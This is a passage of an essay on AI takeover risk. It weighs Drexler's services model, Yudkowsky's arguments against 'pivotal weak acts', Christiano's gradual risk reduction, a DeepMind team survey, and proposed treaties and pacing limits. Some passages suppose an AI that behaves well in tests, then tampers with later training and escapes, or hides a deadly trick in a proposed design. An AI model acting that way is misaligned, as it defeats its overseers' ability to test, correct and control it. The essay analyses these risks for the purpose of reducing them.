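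Shah suggested that Drexler would not expect such an agent to take over, because it would be little more capable than the services around it. Dai replied that in that case Drexler would not need special defences against AGI. Shah himself expected a delay because existing methods produced systems that plan over a limited period, and nobody clearly knew how to use them for very long-term planning. But the strategic advisers in Drexler's report would already have to plan for the long term, and Dai saw no reason why someone could not connect one to a system that carries out its plans. The combination would resemble Tallinn's "master" program, with a strategic adviser in place of the tool. Shah accepted that the point was crucial, and that Drexler's arguments for a delay were not strong enough that everyone should believe them.

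Dai also worried that the services that protect people may depend on many simpler services and so arrive late, and that it would be hard to restrict access to the simpler ones in the meantime. Ngo thought it unlikely that the world would have both powerful services and enough coordination to use them to control new AGIs. Shah put the chance at perhaps 5 percent, a number he described as completely made up.

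### The forecast and what happened

Drexler's report appeared a month before OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. In the report, he called it implausible that applying deep reinforcement learning to a single system would be the best way to develop both witty conversation and skilful driving. Developers have since built systems much closer to a single undifferentiated one than he expected. One general-purpose model can now converse, translate, write software and answer medical questions.

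Drexler's exact claim has held up better than the expectation behind it. Language models first became broadly capable by predicting text, and developers added reinforcement learning afterwards. Driverless taxis still run on systems that companies develop for driving.

Drexler revisited the report in July 2023 and conceded part of this. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but language models showed that one technology could provide many. He wrote that this undercut his argument about the complexity of general agents "significantly (but not decisively)". It also suggested that such agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and he now considered it likely that people would develop them. But he maintained that his model fitted reality quite well, because developers adapt general models to particular jobs with further training and instructions.

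Today's teams of agents partly support Drexler's proposal. Developers divide a large job among many agents and have some check the work of others, much as he proposed. However, the agents are often copies of the same general model. A system trained only to translate can't do much else, but a general model instructed to translate can also plan and write software. Its instructions, its training and the limits on its access keep it to the task. Anyone who downloads an open-weight general model gets all its abilities and can change the instructions.

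Shah refined his forecast two years after his summary. He expected structured systems to perform the most complex tasks at any given time, and single systems to take over those tasks as data and computation grew. This forecast fits current practice better than a permanent division into specialised services does, because developers now use teams of agents for jobs that are too large for one agent.

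Agents also followed services quickly. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and by 2025 the leading companies were selling agents based on the same kind of model. Drexler's scheme always allowed agents with bounded tasks, and none of these products is the self-modifying AGI he had in mind, so superintelligent services could still come before it. But turning a service into an agent proved fairly easy, and large companies did it to make money. This weakens his hope that commercial pressure would favour services, and supports Dai's doubt that defenders would have long to prepare.

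Drexler has since relied less on specialised systems. In *The Open Agency Model*, he argues for "open agencies", in which people give guidance and delegate planning and implementation to AI systems, instead of entrusting the whole job to one opaque agent. His *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which draws together two years of essays, keeps this idea of structured workflows and says more about rivalry. He argues that the prospect of abundance changes what rivals stand to gain from conflict, that uncertainty gives them reason to cooperate, and that structured transparency would let them verify each other's conduct. He still treats intelligence as a resource, not an entity. In *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who has read Drexler's work on AI for more than a decade, describes "a deep rejection of anthropomorphism" as one of its cornerstones.

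## Whether limited systems can help people end the danger

Drexler's defences depend on superintelligent services. Many people hope that much weaker systems could also help end the danger, but Yudkowsky argues in point 7 of "AGI Ruin" that they cannot. He denies that there is any "pivotal weak act", meaning a use of AI that stops everyone else from building a lethal AGI even though the system is too weak to do great harm. In the edited text on MIRI's website, he calls such acts "pivotal weak uses".

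He reasons roughly as follows:

1. Stopping all other developers takes great power, because they will resist and are about as capable as whoever tries to stop them.
2. If it took little power, people could do it now without waiting for AI.
3. They cannot do it now, so they would need a system that can do things they could not work out for themselves.
4. Such a system is too capable to be passively safe.

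Step 4 does not always follow from step 3. People may be unable to do something because it takes too many hours of skilled work, or because they lack evidence that would convince a rival. A fairly limited tool can remove either obstacle. For example, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear missiles in 1972, each relied on its own satellites to check on the other. The satellites were passively safe, yet they made possible an agreement that the two sides could not otherwise have verified. But they helped only because both governments wanted an agreement, whereas Yudkowsky has in mind rivals who do not want to stop.

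*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a reassessment of Yudkowsky's essay by the pseudonymous writer lc, gives a more recent example. AI models are much better than lc at finding security flaws, mostly because they can do more work, such as reading all of a program's source code and testing dozens of unusual cases while lc sleeps. If they explained what they did, lc could understand almost all of it.

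### A system that only outputs checked proofs

People can trust an AI's mathematical proof without trusting the AI. The AI writes the proof in a formal language, and a separate proof checker, which is a small, verified program, tests every step against fixed rules. Kleppmann explained in *Prediction* (2025) that it does not matter if the model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof.

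In *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a dialogue on the website Arbital, Yudkowsky takes this idea to its limit. Alice wants an AI that only answers questions. Bob objects that it could manipulate the people who read its answers, even with only a few bits if they ask which policy to adopt. Alice eventually proposes a sealed system that tries to prove theorems people have chosen in advance, using the standard axioms of set theory. It passes its proof to a checker, which outputs a 1 or a 0 before thermite destroys it. Bob agrees that this might work, but says the system is now useless.

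When Alice suggests trying the Riemann hypothesis, Bob asks how that would save the world. She says the system could take mathematics further than people would in two hundred years. He replies that this would put MIRI's research perhaps a week or a month ahead, because most of the work there is thinking of theorems rather than proving them. Alice then wants the system to suggest theorems too, which worries Bob again, because a system that outlines a design for an AI and proves something about it could hide a deadly trick in the design. Letting the system suggest theorems would make it useful to MIRI, but would also let it influence what people build.

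Yudkowsky has not ruled out that someone will find a better use for limited systems. He told Richard Ngo in 2021 that if an AI could save the world only by proving theorems, without having to explain them to people, building one would become the obvious research priority. He added that he would not know how to build it safely.

Software security is a more practical use. People already know how to prove that a program has a particular security property, but the work is so slow that verifying seL4, the core of one operating system, took 20 person-years. Kleppmann predicts that AI will greatly reduce the labour these proofs require, allowing people to verify much more software. Labour is the main obstacle, which counts against the idea that whatever people cannot do now must require dangerous intelligence.

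Each proof covers only the property someone wrote down. For example, a proof that a program cannot crash with a memory error does not show that the program does its job correctly. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches what users need. Unlike Alice's sealed box, the system that writes the proofs may be a general-purpose model that can edit code. The proofs can be trusted because the checker verifies them, but this does not show that the model is safe.

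Proofs like these could prevent some disasters. One of the dangerous systems Yudkowsky describes in point 3 breaks into other people's computers and uses them to build something smarter than itself. Verified software would leave it fewer ways in and make it harder for thieves to copy a leading company's model. But verified software would not stop a rival from training a lethal AGI on its own computers, which is the case point 5 is about.

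### Lowering the risk gradually

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, replied to Yudkowsky in June 2022 in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He thinks the search for one pivotal act is misguided, because aligned AI systems can greatly reduce the risk without any decisive step. They can advance alignment research and demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous. They can also use up "free energy", by which he means whatever an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. For instance, a hostile system has less to exploit if safer systems have already fixed the easy security flaws and taken the most profitable work.

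Christiano also objects to pivotal acts on political grounds. He argues that a company powerful enough to restrict everyone's computers could also dictate a new world order, and that existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks ordinary influence on policy is a more realistic way to get such restrictions, though he agrees with Yudkowsky that a policy of not building powerful AI would be very hard to achieve.

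Gradual help can end the danger only if the risk keeps falling. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent a year, which leaves a 12 percent chance of surviving 20 years. If safety work permanently cuts the yearly risk to 5 percent, the chance of surviving 20 years rises to 36 percent, but the chance of surviving longer periods still shrinks towards zero. If the risk starts at 10 percent and halves every year, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 81 percent. Christiano's approach therefore works only if safety work reduces the risk faster than the growing number of able developers increases it.

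The risk may also change suddenly. One commenter on lc's post imagined a series of models that all seem harmless, followed by a slightly stronger one that behaves well in tests but then tampers with later training runs and escapes. In that case, people could demonstrate little danger until very late.

Christiano is hopeful about alignment research because he expects AI to give useful help with it before becoming catastrophically dangerous. He argues that by the time AI systems can double the pace of AI research, they can also greatly speed up alignment research. But he concedes that this "doesn't make the problem go away", since if people cannot solve alignment, it is unclear why AI systems would.

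AI help that speeds up all research equally does not change which problem people solve first. Suppose that, without AI help, alignment needs another 20 years of research and a lethal AGI another 10. If AI makes both kinds of research five times as fast, alignment takes four years and the AGI takes two, so the AGI still comes first. For alignment to be finished in time, AI would have to speed up alignment research by more than twice the factor by which it speeds up the research that leads to AGI.

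Commenters on lc's post disagreed about whether AI models help safety research or capabilities research more. lc argues that companies can train models on tasks that help with alignment, such as reviewing transcripts or detecting reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward by cheating. One commenter, Habryka, answered that models are much better at software engineering, which speeds up AI development, than at the conceptual research that alignment needs. Another replied that published results on automated safety research are stronger than those on automated capabilities research, partly because safety experiments often need less computation. But companies have commercial reasons to keep their best capabilities research secret, so published results are a poor basis for this comparison.

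People may also have very little time to use this help. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks uncontrollable superintelligence could arrive within a year of AI automating AI research, according to Rob Wiblin's introduction to his interview with her.

### What eight DeepMind researchers thought

In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), eight members of the team rated each of Yudkowsky's arguments on a scale from agree to disagree and added anonymous comments. Some worked from the original essay and others from short summaries.

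Point 5 was among the arguments that most divided respondents, along with points 4, 7 and 9. In the published comments, two respondents agreed with it and three disagreed. One supporter wrote "Agree (assuming #4)", and the other wrote that a weak system "doesn't end the risk period". Of the three who disagreed, one thought that narrow AI could help people cooperate. The other two disagreed "more on principle" and held that researchers should work out how to end the danger with somewhat narrow systems. They called this a problem to solve, not something people can "just do".

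"Agree (assuming #4)" is the most informative of these comments because it makes point 5 depend on whether people can agree to stop building AGI. If a limited system could help them reach and enforce such an agreement, building it might help end the danger. None of the published comments on point 4 fully agreed with it. Three respondents were unsure and one mostly disagreed. One of the unsure respondents thought that cooperation among Western laboratories might be enough to end the acute risk period, or at least to buy time.

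Some of the dispute over point 5 may come from its wording. Its label in the survey was "Narrow AI is insufficient", but its summary was "We can't just build a very weak system." A narrow system can be very powerful at one task, so a respondent could consistently reject the label and accept the summary. The organiser noted that people often accepted an argument as stated but disagreed about how much it added to the risk, and that it would have been better to have them rate the two separately.

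The team disagreed more strongly with point 6. They thought it necessary to end the acute risk period, but not through a sudden act by a small group. Team member Victoria Krakovna said in *Victoria Krakovna on AGI Ruin* that the idea of a pivotal act assumes there is no other way to keep others from deploying unaligned AGI. She was hopeful about cooperation between Western companies but less so about global cooperation, which she thought might not be necessary. The spread of open-weight models, many of them Chinese, makes it harder to believe that an agreement among Western companies would be enough. Eight people from one company are too few to represent expert opinion, but they had all read the essay and worked on the problem it describes.

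### Agreements to stop or slow down

Yudkowsky has since campaigned for governments to halt the development of superintelligence. This is consistent with point 5 of his essay, because a halt that governments enforce everywhere restrains every developer, whereas a weak system restrains only the one that builds it. Point 4 also allows for such a halt, if it covers both hardware and software. The proposal fits less well with point 7, where he writes that people cannot solve the problem now. Campaigning for a treaty implies that he thinks people could achieve one without a powerful AI.

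lc cites Yudkowsky's support for a halt as evidence against point 4, and argues that serious governments could prevent dangerous development for more than two years. Training a leading model has become far more expensive since 2022, and making and running one takes the cooperation of hundreds of thousands of people. A commenter replied that point 4 concerns how long a halt would last, since someone in a small country could eventually build AGI with the chips available there. The two claims are compatible. A treaty could hold for years while the computation needed for a lethal AGI kept falling, unless it also stopped the research that makes training cheaper.

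Under MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computation used in training runs and track AI chips to verify compliance. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. The research ban would probably be harder to enforce, because a few people can work on an algorithm without a data center. MIRI accepts that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

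The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. Its signatories include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The statement is not binding, but it may make a treaty easier to negotiate by showing governments that a prohibition has support.

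Leading companies have begun to discuss a slower pace, though not a halt. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for coordination on pacing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The company also plans to let outside evaluators work inside it. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed "common limits" that each company would promise not to cross until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

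Pachocki would base the limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a language model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan welcomed the proposal in December but argued that loss has drawbacks as a limit, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises. Loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, had almost the same loss but scored 130 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Companies can also change the figure by adjusting how they train and test, and a cap on loss might push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Kaplan would combine several measures, including how well a model can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

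In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose limiting the computation that companies spend on making AI more capable. Companies would then have a reason to relabel this work, so the paper's definition of capabilities activities errs towards counting too much. Companies could still use the rest of their computing power to improve safety.

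Voluntary limits bind only the companies that adopt them, so others can approach the same limit while the leaders wait. At the sixfold yearly improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated, even a developer with a hundredth of the leaders' computing budget would reach it in about two and a half years. A pause would therefore have to produce results within a few years, such as better monitoring or an agreement that binds everyone. It would also lengthen the short period that worries Cotra, which may be its greatest benefit.

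### A lead used for defence

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave an unusually clear example of using a lead to prepare defences. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government, which urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards. Both companies brought their own move forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems.

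According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), the companies have not named the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. This gives defenders time before attackers learn how to exploit the weaknesses. It resembles Drexler's plan to put defences in place before a dangerous agent appears, but the circumstances were unusually favourable because cryptographers had already developed a replacement, so defenders knew what to install. There is no comparable replacement for whatever a lethal AGI might attack.

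The companies also needed some of the most capable models in the world to find the weaknesses, so this example does not show that a weak system can protect everyone. Secrecy helps only until someone else makes the same discovery. Two companies had already made it separately, and they warned in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs".
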